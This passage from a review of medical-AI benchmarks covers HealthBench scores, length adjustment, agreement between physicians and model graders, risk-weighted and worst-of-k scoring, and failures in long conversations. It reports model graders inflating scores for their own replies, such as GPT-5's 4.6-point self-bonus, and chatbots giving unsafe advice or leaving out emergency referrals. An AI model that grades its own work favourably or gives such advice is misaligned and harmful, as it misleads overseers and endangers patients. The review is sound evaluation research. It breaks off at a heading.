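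The table below combines figures from the GPT-5.5 card and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figures for GPT-5.5 are identical in both cards, so the two sets appear comparable.

| Model | Mean reply length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
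| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score but the lowest adjusted score. GPT-6 Astra has the highest adjusted score, but four of the other six models have higher raw scores. An announcement that claims "the best score on HealthBench" could therefore mean either score, so it is useful to check which one.

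*Rubrics as Privileged Information* found almost no correlation between a reply's length and its score (at most 0.08 in either direction), but this is weak evidence against an effect of length. The methods in that study produced replies of similar average length, between 1,157 and 1,700 characters, so there was little variation to detect. The correlation also compares replies to different conversations. A complicated question tends to get a long reply and a low score, which could hide any advantage of length. OpenAI's method avoids this problem by having the same model give longer or shorter answers.

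The length penalty is small enough that adding a useful sentence still raises the score. In the invented rubric, explaining the jaw pain earns 3 of 18 points, or almost 17 on the 100-point scale, while a 150-character sentence loses about 0.9 to the penalty, so only padding lowers the score. However, OpenAI estimated the adjustment on its own models, and another company's models might gain more or less from length. The adjustment is also linear, which can't be right for very short replies, because a model that always returned a blank page would gain 12 points for brevity and keep them all if it triggered no penalties.

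The length penalty per 500 characters is 3.92 points on HealthBench's hard conversations but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses just the criteria that at least two physicians validated. One likely reason for the small penalty is that replies of ordinary length already meet nearly all of those criteria.

### Scores since 2024

When HealthBench came out, models scored well below the maximum. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o got 32.0%. OpenAI later published scores of 41.8% for o1, its first reasoning model, and 59.8% for o1's successor, o3. The Decoder reported that the nearest competitors were xAI's Grok 3 at 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 at 52%.

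Scores have hardly changed since then. The length-adjusted score rose by 0.6 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra's 58.3 doesn't show a decline from o3's 59.8, because o3's score has no length adjustment and OpenAI has since changed the program that runs the test. Over the same period, OpenAI's adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of requests from clinicians, rose from 46.2 to 64.7, so the models were evidently still improving at some medical tasks in ways that HealthBench no longer measures.

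OpenAI explains the flat scores by saying that HealthBench is close to its "noise ceiling" for the best models. Above such a ceiling, differences between scores reflect chance and disputed criteria more than the quality of the replies. The ceiling could be near 60% even though exam scores reach 97%, because each exam question has one right answer, while a HealthBench rubric may include a point that one physician considers essential and another would leave out. Replies that met every criterion would probably also be very long. Nobody has shown where the ceiling lies, and OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but it fits the scores.

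On the Consensus subset, which covers points that physicians agreed on, GPT-4o already scored 88.7% and o3 scored 92.8%. Most of the jump from 32% to 60% on the full test must therefore have come from the more particular criteria. The Consensus results don't support the conclusion, easily drawn from the full-test scores, that GPT-4o gave bad advice most of the time. The improvement could still matter, because GPT-4o missed about 11% of the points on Consensus and GPT-6 Astra misses 4.5%, and a missed point may be the advice to go to hospital.

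Models have more room to improve on the 1,000 hard conversations. OpenAI's models rose from 0.0% for GPT-4o to 31.6% for o3, and GPT-6 Astra has an adjusted score of 36.6% (34.2% raw). Fortune (2026) reported 42.8% for Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026, well above models from Anthropic and Google and slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But OpenAI reported an unadjusted 30.3% for GPT-5.4 that same month, 12.5 points below Muse Spark, so the two companies must have run the test differently.

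A developer can do so in many ways, such as letting the model reason for longer, using an older version of the scoring program, or choosing another grader. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning*, for example, used GPT-4 instead of GPT-4.1 as its grader. HealthBench scores from different sources are thus much harder to compare than MedQA scores, since any computer marks a multiple-choice answer the same way. Comparisons are safer when one tester runs all the models under the same conditions. The independent firm Artificial Analysis includes HealthBench among the additional tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* program.

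### Doctors on the same test

OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies to HealthBench conversations and had these graded the same way as the models' replies. According to The Decoder, physicians who wrote without AI scored lowest. Those who could edit replies from September 2024 models improved on them. By April 2025, unedited replies from the newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored higher than the physicians' replies.

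As OpenAI pointed out, the main limit of this comparison is that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. If the daughter phoned her mother's doctor, the doctor might say, "Bring her in this afternoon. Has she had any trouble seeing?" That takes five seconds and covers the two most valuable items in the invented rubric. But a typical HealthBench rubric has about eleven criteria, and a doctor who writes that briefly loses points for each explanation left out. OpenAI did not adjust for length at the time. The result therefore shows that models are better than doctors at writing the kind of reply HealthBench rewards, which is useful to chatbot developers, but it is weak evidence about which would take better care of the mother.

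OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) answers some of these objections. It compares models' replies with those of physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but could not use AI. A separate panel of physicians judged the replies, so the result did not depend on a model grader. The conversations were meant to be representative, whereas HealthBench favors difficult ones. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free ChatGPT users get, above both the physicians and older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs and failed to ask for context less often.

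This is stronger evidence than the 2025 comparison because haste or a quirk of the rubric can't explain the doctors' scores, but it still concerns only written chat replies. OpenAI did not report whether the panel could tell which replies came from a model, and doctors may recognize ChatGPT's style after reading a few.

The physicians who wrote the replies may have had another disadvantage. OpenAI works with a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, apparently the same group that helped to build HealthBench or one much like it. They have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and the company uses their feedback both to test ChatGPT and to improve it. Its models have therefore had years of guidance on what these physicians like in an answer, while a family doctor writing a reply for the first time has had none. Learning what good doctors want is a sensible way to train a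 health chatbot and doesn't make its advice worse, but it gives OpenAI's models an advantage over other companies' models as well as over doctors. Other developers can narrow the gap by training on the published criteria, as *Rubrics as Privileged Information* did with 2,000 of the conversations, keeping 2,500 others for the final test. After such training, a high score partly reflects how well a model has learned what HealthBench's criteria reward.

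### Criteria from opinion or from guidelines

The preferences in these criteria come from physicians' judgment, much of which can't be looked up. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording of the consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative means a judgment about what a reply ought to be like. By majority vote, the models classified about 70% as normative, though this figure is rough because they agreed with one another only moderately. When several physicians judged whether the same reply met the same criterion, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

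*GAPS*, an October 2025 paper from Peking University People's Hospital and the technology company Ant Group, argues that handwritten rubrics like HealthBench's are subjective and hard to produce in large numbers. Such a rubric doesn't show whether a physician gave ten points to a piece of advice because a large trial supports it or because a professor once taught it. *GAPS* instead derives its criteria from clinical guidelines, in which a panel of experts reviews the research and recommends what to do.

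A program does this automatically, starting from one guideline and the literature around it. It breaks each question into four parts, known as PICO. For the headache, the question might become: in older adults with suspected giant cell arteritis (population), does immediate treatment with glucocorticoids (intervention), compared with waiting for a biopsy (comparator), prevent blindness (outcome)? The program then retrieves the relevant passages and weighs them in the manner of GRADE, a widely used system for rating how far a body of research supports a conclusion. Finally, it writes a full answer and splits it into criteria with citations.

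The positive criteria are divided into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, while the negative ones range from near misses to catastrophic errors. A single catastrophic error fails the whole question, regardless of what else the reply gets right. On HealthBench, by contrast, several good sentences can offset the points lost for a dangerous one.

So far the team has published a set of 92 questions with 1,691 criteria, all on the most common type of lung cancer. Agreement with clinicians' judgment was 90%. GPT-5 met more than 80% of the must-have criteria on the two easier levels of question, but all five models met far fewer of the should-have criteria and very few of the nice-to-have ones. A single percentage would not show whether a model left out the treatment or a remark about follow-up, a difference that matters to a patient.

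The catastrophic errors are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 triggered 3.3% of these criteria on simple factual questions and 25% on the hardest level, where the evidence is thin or conflicting. The hardest level has only seven questions, with about 16 such criteria in total, so 25% is roughly four errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no catastrophic errors at any level.

The team could also reword a question and keep its criteria, which isolates the effect of the wording. Irrelevant details barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a false premise in the question lowered its score on treatment decisions from 0.62 to 0.33. The daughter's remark about the dentures is a premise of this kind, although she phrased it as a question.

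When criteria have citations, a doctor who disagrees with one can look up its source, and the program can derive new ones when the guideline changes. These criteria still depend partly on opinion, because guideline panels use their own judgment where there are no good trials, and ranking items as essential or optional for the program also requires judgment. Firm advice can also rest on weak evidence. For example, no ethical trial could leave half the patients with suspected arteritis untreated to see how many go blind, so a strict grading of the evidence might rate immediate treatment lower than any neurologist would.

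The approach also works best for questions that guidelines address. The program discards cases for which it finds no support in the literature, but a doctor might particularly want a second opinion on those cases. Many of HealthBench's criteria concern things that guidelines rarely cover, such as whether a reply suits the reader's level of knowledge or asks for a missing fact before giving advice. A guideline on arteritis can supply the criterion that the mother needs treatment without delay, but a physician or a panel of physicians still has to judge whether the reply makes that clear to a daughter who hopes it can wait.

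## How far physicians and model graders agree

A reply to the daughter might say, "It would be best to have your mom seen soon, ideally today." One physician may decide that this meets the criterion of telling her that a doctor should see her mother today. Another may decide that "ideally" leaves her free to wait until next Thursday. The criterion is worth 10 of the 18 points in the invented rubric. On HealthBench, a language model makes tens of thousands of such decisions about every model tested, and the reliability of the scores depends on them.

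### Accuracy and macro-F1

To check a model grader, researchers ask physicians to judge a sample of replies against the same criteria and then compare the two sets of verdicts. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match, can make a poor grader look good. Of the physicians' verdicts that OpenAI published with HealthBench, 77% are "met," so a grader that marked every criterion "met" would be 77% accurate.

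Researchers therefore prefer macro-F1. They first calculate an F1 score for each of the two verdicts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "met," TP counts the cases where grader and physician both say "met," FP those where only the grader does, and FN those where only the physician does. The F1 for "not met" works the same way, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the grader that always says "met" gets:

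- F1 for "met" = 2 × 770 / (2 × 770 + 230 + 0) = 0.87
- F1 for "not met" = 0 / (0 + 0 + 230) = 0
- macro-F1 = (0.87 + 0) / 2 = 0.44

A grader that said "met" at random 77% of the time would get 0.50, so a useful grader has to score well above that.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed the same published verdicts to find out why physicians disagree. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged against one of the 34 consensus criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and nearly all of these disagreements had no majority because 94.1% of all cases were judged by exactly two physicians.

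Two physicians thus agree about 77.5% of the time, only slightly more often than a physician agrees with the grader that always outputs "met." But their macro-F1 works out to about 0.68, because they also agree on many of the replies that fail.

Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance in the verdicts ("met" or "not met") by source. The physician's identity explained 2.4% and the criterion 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed.

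They interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgment of particular cases. This overstates the noise because their statistical model has no term for the reply itself. Even if physicians agreed perfectly, some replies would meet a criterion and others would not, and the model would leave most of that variation unexplained. The disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of the noise. With two verdicts per case, coded as 0 and 1, disagreement contributes half its rate to the variance, or about 0.11 of the total 0.18. So physicians' disagreement accounts for roughly three-fifths of the variance, and about a fifth reflects real differences between replies.

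It is also unclear how much of this disagreement comes from physicians' own inconsistency, since no physician judged the same case twice. It could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Physicians disagree most about borderline replies, such as the one with "ideally today." This is partly by definition, because the researchers measured a reply's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, so a reply that splits two physicians scores in the middle. When they left the verdict being predicted out of that share, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

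Missing context is a more useful clue to why physicians disagree, because the conversations had already been labeled for it in a separate group process. In the 8,526 labeled cases, physicians disagreed 13.2% of the time when the conversation contained no particular uncertainty. When information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, they disagreed 28.0% of the time, which makes the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was medical, meaning more information would not have resolved it, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

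In the headache example, physicians can be unsure whether the mother has arteritis and still agree on what a good reply should say. They are more likely to disagree if they don't know whether she can get to a clinic today, or whether her doctor has already examined her for the same pain, because each physician then assumes something different and judges the reply accordingly.

### Writing cases that physicians can judge

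A conversation that contains every fact cannot test whether a model asks for what is missing. Case writers can instead leave the gap in the message and give graders a note describing the mother's situation and identifying the deliberate gap. They can also make the criterion more definite, for example by replacing "seeks appropriate context," which leaves each physician to decide what is appropriate, with "asks whether her mother's eyesight has changed."

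If cases with missing context became no more contentious than the others, disagreement in the labeled set would fall from about 19% to about 13%. This is a larger drop than one might expect given that the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of the disagreement would remain. The estimated drop assumes that missing context causes the disagreement, which nobody has yet tested by adding context and asking physicians to judge the replies again.

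Graders probably agree more often on yes-or-no criteria than on rating scales. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which 15 clinicians rated replies on four-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and safety. They chose the same point only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the scenario.

### How model graders compare

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated the check before using GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. On a random sample of 3,000 published cases, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and physicians scored 0.681 against one another. The check shows that outsiders can reproduce OpenAI's result, but it is hardly independent evidence because the cases came from the same file.

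The physicians' verdicts also cover only the 34 consensus criteria, but 85% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues applied to the Overviews were each specific to a single conversation. GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at grading those.

One of their results suggests that GPT-4.1 can miss many problems when it grades against a general criterion. It found no factual errors in 93.4% of the Overviews it checked against a general accuracy criterion. But among those that passed and also had criteria naming specific claims to avoid, 28% made a claim that physicians had listed as inaccurate or potentially harmful. Some of these claims may be risky without being false, but an error is still easier to spot when a physician has already described it.

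*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, judged 11 models' replies to 250 of the cases, producing 82,500 matched pairs of verdicts. Agreement between the two groups averaged a macro-F1 of 0.772. As a grader, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against the two groups. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.777, and 0.826 after training on physicians' verdicts.

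The Chinese physicians in ClinConsensus agreed about 77% of the time, as did the physicians who judged HealthBench replies, although their macro-F1 was higher (0.772 versus 0.681). Macro-F1 depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on agreement. About half of the ClinConsensus verdicts were "met," and with such an even split, macro-F1 is nearly the same as plain agreement, so 0.772 corresponds to about 77%.

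*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses real online consultations from a Chinese internet hospital, including the photographs and test reports patients uploaded. A panel of physicians and three model graders judged Claude Opus 4.7's replies to 200 of the cases against 1,797 criteria. The model graders' agreement with the physicians was between 0.81 and 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and is not comparable with macro-F1.

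In both studies, the model graders gave lower scores than the physicians. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the ClinConsensus criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. In MedRealMM, the physicians gave Claude's replies an average score of 59.5, and the three model graders gave the same replies average scores between 49.3 and 52.7.

In MedRealMM, GPT-5 and the physicians differed mostly on positive criteria, where their agreement was 0.768, compared with 0.920 on negative criteria. The negative figure may overstate agreement, because a good model seldom makes the listed mistakes and both graders can easily agree that a mistake is absent. The lower figure is consistent with how doctors read. If a reply says "take her to the emergency department now," a physician may credit it with explaining that the symptoms are serious, while a model grader may give credit only if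 a sentence says so.

Such strictness could distort comparisons between models and doctors. MedRealMM also scores the short replies that the hospital's doctors originally sent, and a grader that gives no credit for what a reply implies would probably lower the doctors' scores more than those of a model that writes longer replies. The panel judged only Claude's replies, so the size of this effect is unknown.

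### Is a physician's level of agreement good enough?

Benchmark developers have a good practical reason to accept a grader that agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. If they hired physicians, they could usually afford only one or two per reply, so a grader that matches a second physician gives verdicts of similar quality at a tiny fraction of the cost. No grader can agree perfectly with people who contradict each other, so Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's 0.709 largely to the physicians' disagreement rather than to a weakness of the model.

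But matching physicians' agreement with one another is a lower standard than it sounds, because a grader can exceed it. In ClinConsensus, the trained Qwen3-8B agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other. This is possible because every physician has some individual quirks, and a grader that has learned the typical verdict doesn't add quirks of its own.

The same effect complicates the results of *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians judging independently had an F1 of 0.756 with each other, and all nine model grader set-ups scored higher, from 0.795 to 0.851. But the graders were compared with final labels that a team had settled after discussing the disagreements. A single physician would probably also agree more closely with those labels than with another physician.

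The direction of grading errors matters more than their number. If 50 physicians share the work, one may be too strict about urgency and another too lenient, and much of this averages out. A single model grader applies the same bias to every reply. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 as a grader has a macro-F1 within 0.02 of the physicians' own, but it marks roughly 16 percentage points fewer criteria as met than they do.

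Model graders are not consistently strict or lenient, so their scores can't be corrected as if the bias were constant. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared model graders with physicians on five sets of clinical cases. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 71% on one set where physicians gave 88%, but 82% on another where physicians gave 78%. On a set of four landmark diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 74%, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. No untrained model matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five sets, so a grader needs to be checked again for each kind of task.

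Some tests of whether a model grader is good enough are too easy to pass. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, three senior physicians judged 159 replies, and their majority vote served as the reference. The model grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 includes their average. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

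Physicians and a model grader could agree on every verdict and still be applying a bad criterion. Hisada and colleagues found HealthBench rubrics that deducted points for correct first aid, or that both rewarded and penalized stopping the same drug. When they translated a Brazilian case of chest pain into Japanese without adapting it, the rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. The grader applied both versions of this criterion correctly, failing all 54 replies under the original and passing 48 once it required Japan's number.

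### Graders that favor their own models

A model grader may also prefer replies that resemble its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models answer HealthBench conversations and grade one another's replies. They compared each grader's scores with the majority verdict of five models and corrected for how strict or lenient that grader was overall. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many on the 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself 10.9 too many. Others showed no bias toward their own replies, and Meta's two Llama models graded theirs relatively harshly.

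HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade OpenAI's models, so the grader might favor them. Pombal and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1, but their results give little reason to assume that it does. GPT-5 scored gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, 1.5 points too low, and gpt-oss-120b scored GPT-5 2.0 points too low. Google's Gemma 3 4B, however, scored both larger models in its family too high.

Self-preference is much more obvious when graders rank whole answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

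The bias became slightly smaller when Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer. It stayed about the same, at 1.26 positions, when they removed the criteria and asked only for an overall ranking. So neither name recognition nor the wording of the criteria explains it. A likelier reason is that a model writes and judges answers by the same standards. For example, a model that begins its replies about headache with a list of warning signs would also give credit for beginning that way.

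Physicians have not yet reviewed these answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol could be right about its own answers and the other seven models wrong, but the same can hardly be true of all eight. Buckley and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini for this bias on four of their five sets and found no systematic preference. The grading format may partly explain why studies differ. On a test of following instructions, Pombal and colleagues found much worse self-preference when a grader compared two replies directly than when it checked one reply against criteria. HealthBench's format is therefore probably among those less prone to the bias, although a bias of four or five points is still possible.

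### Errors that graders share

A common remedy is to use several graders from different companies, as MedHELM does with its jury of models. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A panel also cannot correct mistakes that all its members make. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the three graders agreed with one another (0.87 to 0.89) more than with the physicians, and all three were too strict. Without the physicians' ratings, a reader could have mistaken the graders' agreement for accuracy.

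A jury of models can agree with physicians less often than its best member does. On Buckley and colleagues' landmark cases, Gemini alone agreed with the physicians on 68% of the answers, but a combination of Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on only 44%, because GPT-5 and Claude were both too harsh. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study, with five model judges, in which a jury improved agreement with clinicians only slightly.

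Training on physicians' verdicts seems to work better. Buckley and colleagues tuned a mid-sized model on 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on all five sets. Including a few scored examples in the untuned model's prompt did not help consistently. But a tuned grader learns the preferences of the physicians whose verdicts it was trained on. If they were lenient, it will be lenient too, and checking it against the same physicians will not reveal the problem.

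### Small gaps between models

Random grading errors matter less in a large benchmark because they tend to average out. In Hisada and colleagues' study, the best grader's score for a single conversation differed from the physicians' final score by 14 points on average. If these errors were purely random, they would shift a model's average by about 2 points over 79 conversations but by only about a quarter of a point over HealthBench's 5,000.

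A bias that affects all models equally does not change their ranking. Zheng and colleagues found that two graders, the strict GPT-5.1 and the trained Qwen3-8B, agreed on four of the top five models despite giving quite different scores. But they agreed on only two of the top three, so the choice of grader still affected which models ranked highest.

Small gaps between scores become unreliable when a grader's bias differs from model to model, and a larger benchmark doesn't help. GPT-5 gives its own replies a 4.6-point bonus, several times the 0.6 points that separate it from GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench after adjustment for length. That comparison is somewhat protected because the same grader judged both models and was neither of them. A two-point lead over another company's model is harder to trust. Some models' replies are also harder to judge than others. In ClinConsensus, agreement between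 the two groups of physicians reached a macro-F1 of 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's replies but only 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's, which more often left details such as emergency thresholds or follow-up plans implicit.

When two models have close scores, a second grader from an unrelated model family can show whether their ranking holds, and physicians can then judge the replies on which the graders differ. The physicians would also need to review a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that both graders make. The graders are unlikely to flag difficult cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), strong models came close to an individual physician's level of agreement but seldom declined to give a verdict.

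## Scoring harm, omissions and inconsistency

Even with error-free grading, a dangerous model could get a good average. Suppose two models each answer the daughter's message 100 times. The first leaves out some minor point every time and always scores 0.9. The second writes a perfect reply 90 times, but 10 times it tells her that next Thursday is fine and scores zero. Both average 0.9, although only the second could lead to the mother losing her sight. Negative points like HealthBench's would lower the second average somewhat, but a reader who sees only the average couldn't tell why.

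### Weighting criteria by risk

One remedy is to make dangerous mistakes count for more. For Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, seven senior clinicians rated the clinical risk behind 30 criteria, in three rounds, until they agreed. Seventeen criteria concern safety, such as recognizing life-threatening symptoms or a lethal drug interaction. The other 13 concern effectiveness, such as following guidelines or planning follow-up. Safety criteria carry weights of up to 5, for an immediate threat to life, and effectiveness criteria up to 3. The benchmark has 2,069 open-ended questions from 26 clinical departments, and the total is a weighted average:

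total = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of the criterion it tests.

Six models, tested in May and June 2025, averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness, and their scores were 13.3% lower on questions with a weight of 4 or 5 than on the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are worse at avoiding harm than at being useful. But part of the gap may come from the scoring. In their list of criteria, 15 of the 17 safety items are all-or-nothing, compared with three of the 13 effectiveness items (the article's text gives different counts, but safety items are still more often all-or-nothing). A mostly correct reply can therefore get zero on a safety question but partial credit on an effectiveness question.

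MedGPT was the clear winner, scoring 0.912 on safety and 0.861 on effectiveness. Its maker, the Chinese company Medlinker, is the first affiliation listed on the paper, so the result needs independent confirmation. DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models tested, graded the responses. Three other graders ranked the models almost identically, but their scores differed from DeepSeek-R1's by roughly 0.23 to 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than absolute claims, such as that models are "55% safe."

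A weighted average can still hide a dangerous failure. A model that fails one question of weight 5 but gets full marks on five questions of weight 3 scores 15/20, or 75%.

### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

A reply can do harm through bad advice or by leaving out something the reader needs. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. Google's Gemini said a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants. Meta's Llama advised a parent to ask a suicidal child directly about any plans, which is good advice, but never mentioned taking the child to the emergency department if the answer was yes.

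In late 2024, the team asked four public chatbots 222 everyday questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Physicians judged all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The share they rated problematic ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share they rated unsafe ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient before giving advice.

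Only one physician judged the answers to each question, no doctors wrote answers for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all four models tested. Draelos and colleagues estimate that, with 43 million Americans asking chatbots medical questions each month, a 5% rate of unsafe answers means over two million a month. This estimate holds only if the usual question is as risky as theirs, but they deliberately chose questions that seek advice because unsafe answers to those can do the most harm.

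However, their method can reveal harms that no rubric writer foresaw. For example, GPT-4o recommended shaking a child's head to get playdough out of an ear, and a physician writing a rubric would probably not think to include a criterion against that.

Omissions are harder to catch this way, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, therefore listed the possible actions beforehand. They began with 100 real cases in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists at Stanford for advice. Eight models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 in total. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 means that taking it could, and a 4 to 6 means that the balance is uncertain. An error counts as severe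 only if all three physicians rated it so.

Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, and found that this inaction could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system's rate was two-thirds of that.

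The share of omissions is probably somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues' model grader often counted an action as missing when the reply merely implied it. Many of the missing items were counseling or follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the doctor who asked.

Physicians make such omissions too. In the same study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for some of these cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 scored higher than those using conventional resources, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone and often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

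A model can also omit a question. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *MTDiag* with a patient who has had a headache for three weeks and turns out to have giant cell arteritis. One model asks about the scalp, jaw and eyesight and finds the disease, while another asks about stress, screen time and hydration and settles on a tension headache. The second model gives no advice that is dangerous in itself, but *MTDiag* classes the result as harm through delayed care.

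### The worst of several answers

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply one day and a bad one the next. Suppose a model leaves out the emergency warning in 10% of its answers. If ten daughters send it the same message, the chance that at least one of them gets no warning is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 1 − 0.349 ≈ 65%

The worst-of-k score measures inconsistency as the expected lowest score among k answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model includes a needed warning in 90% of its answers, and an answer scores 1 with the warning and 0 without it. The model's average score is 0.90, but its worst-of-ten score is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, because the lowest of ten scores is 1 only when all ten answers contain the warning.

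Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 60 of their questions in the preprint *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025). They collected ten answers to each question, drew k of the ten at random, noted the lowest score, and averaged these lowest scores over all the questions. At k = 10, even MedGPT had lost about a third of its score. DeepSeek-R1 fell to about 0.4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to below 0.1. The drop depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. They ran the main test at 1.0. At 0.2, most models' scores dropped less, and their order stayed largely the same.

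A high worst-of-k score doesn't mean a model is safe. Imagine a model that always omits the warning for one message in ten and never omits it for the other nine. It also averages 0.90, and its worst-of-ten score is 0.90 too, because repeating a message doesn't change whether the warning appears. If the daughter's message is one of those that fail, she won't get the warning however often she asks. The 65% figure assumes that every answer carries the same 10% risk. A benchmark needs both the worst-of-k score, to expose inconsistency, and a count of the prompts on which a model reliably fails.

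### Facts that get lost in a long conversation

A user might mention early in a chat that her mother takes a blood thinner, then ask twenty messages later which painkiller to buy for her. Recommending ibuprofen could lead to serious bleeding, although the same answer might be fine for someone else.

*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 dialogues designed to expose such failures. They average 22 turns, and the longest has 52. Models drafted the dialogues, and staff with medical degrees edited them. The last message in each is designed to induce an error. In the largest group, 152 dialogues, the model has to remember and connect earlier facts. For example, a user may ask about several relatives and finish with "How should he be treated?", so the model must work out who "he" is and recall his symptoms. In another group, the user's account is vague or contradictory. One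 patient first reports diarrhea seven or eight times and later three or four times a day, and the model should ask which is right.

The best of 17 models, GPT-5, handled 59.75% of the dialogues correctly. It got 63% of the memory cases right but only 50% of those that required it to ask for clarification. GPT-4o got 34% and 22% right, respectively.

Yang and colleagues kept the questions that several models had failed, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 goes wrong in 40% of long medical conversations. The score also combines dangerous errors with simple failures to follow instructions. In one dialogue, the model is instructed to discuss only medicine, and it fails because it suggests fun games when the user asks for them. The memory result is more relevant to patient safety than the total score.

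### Too little urgency and too much

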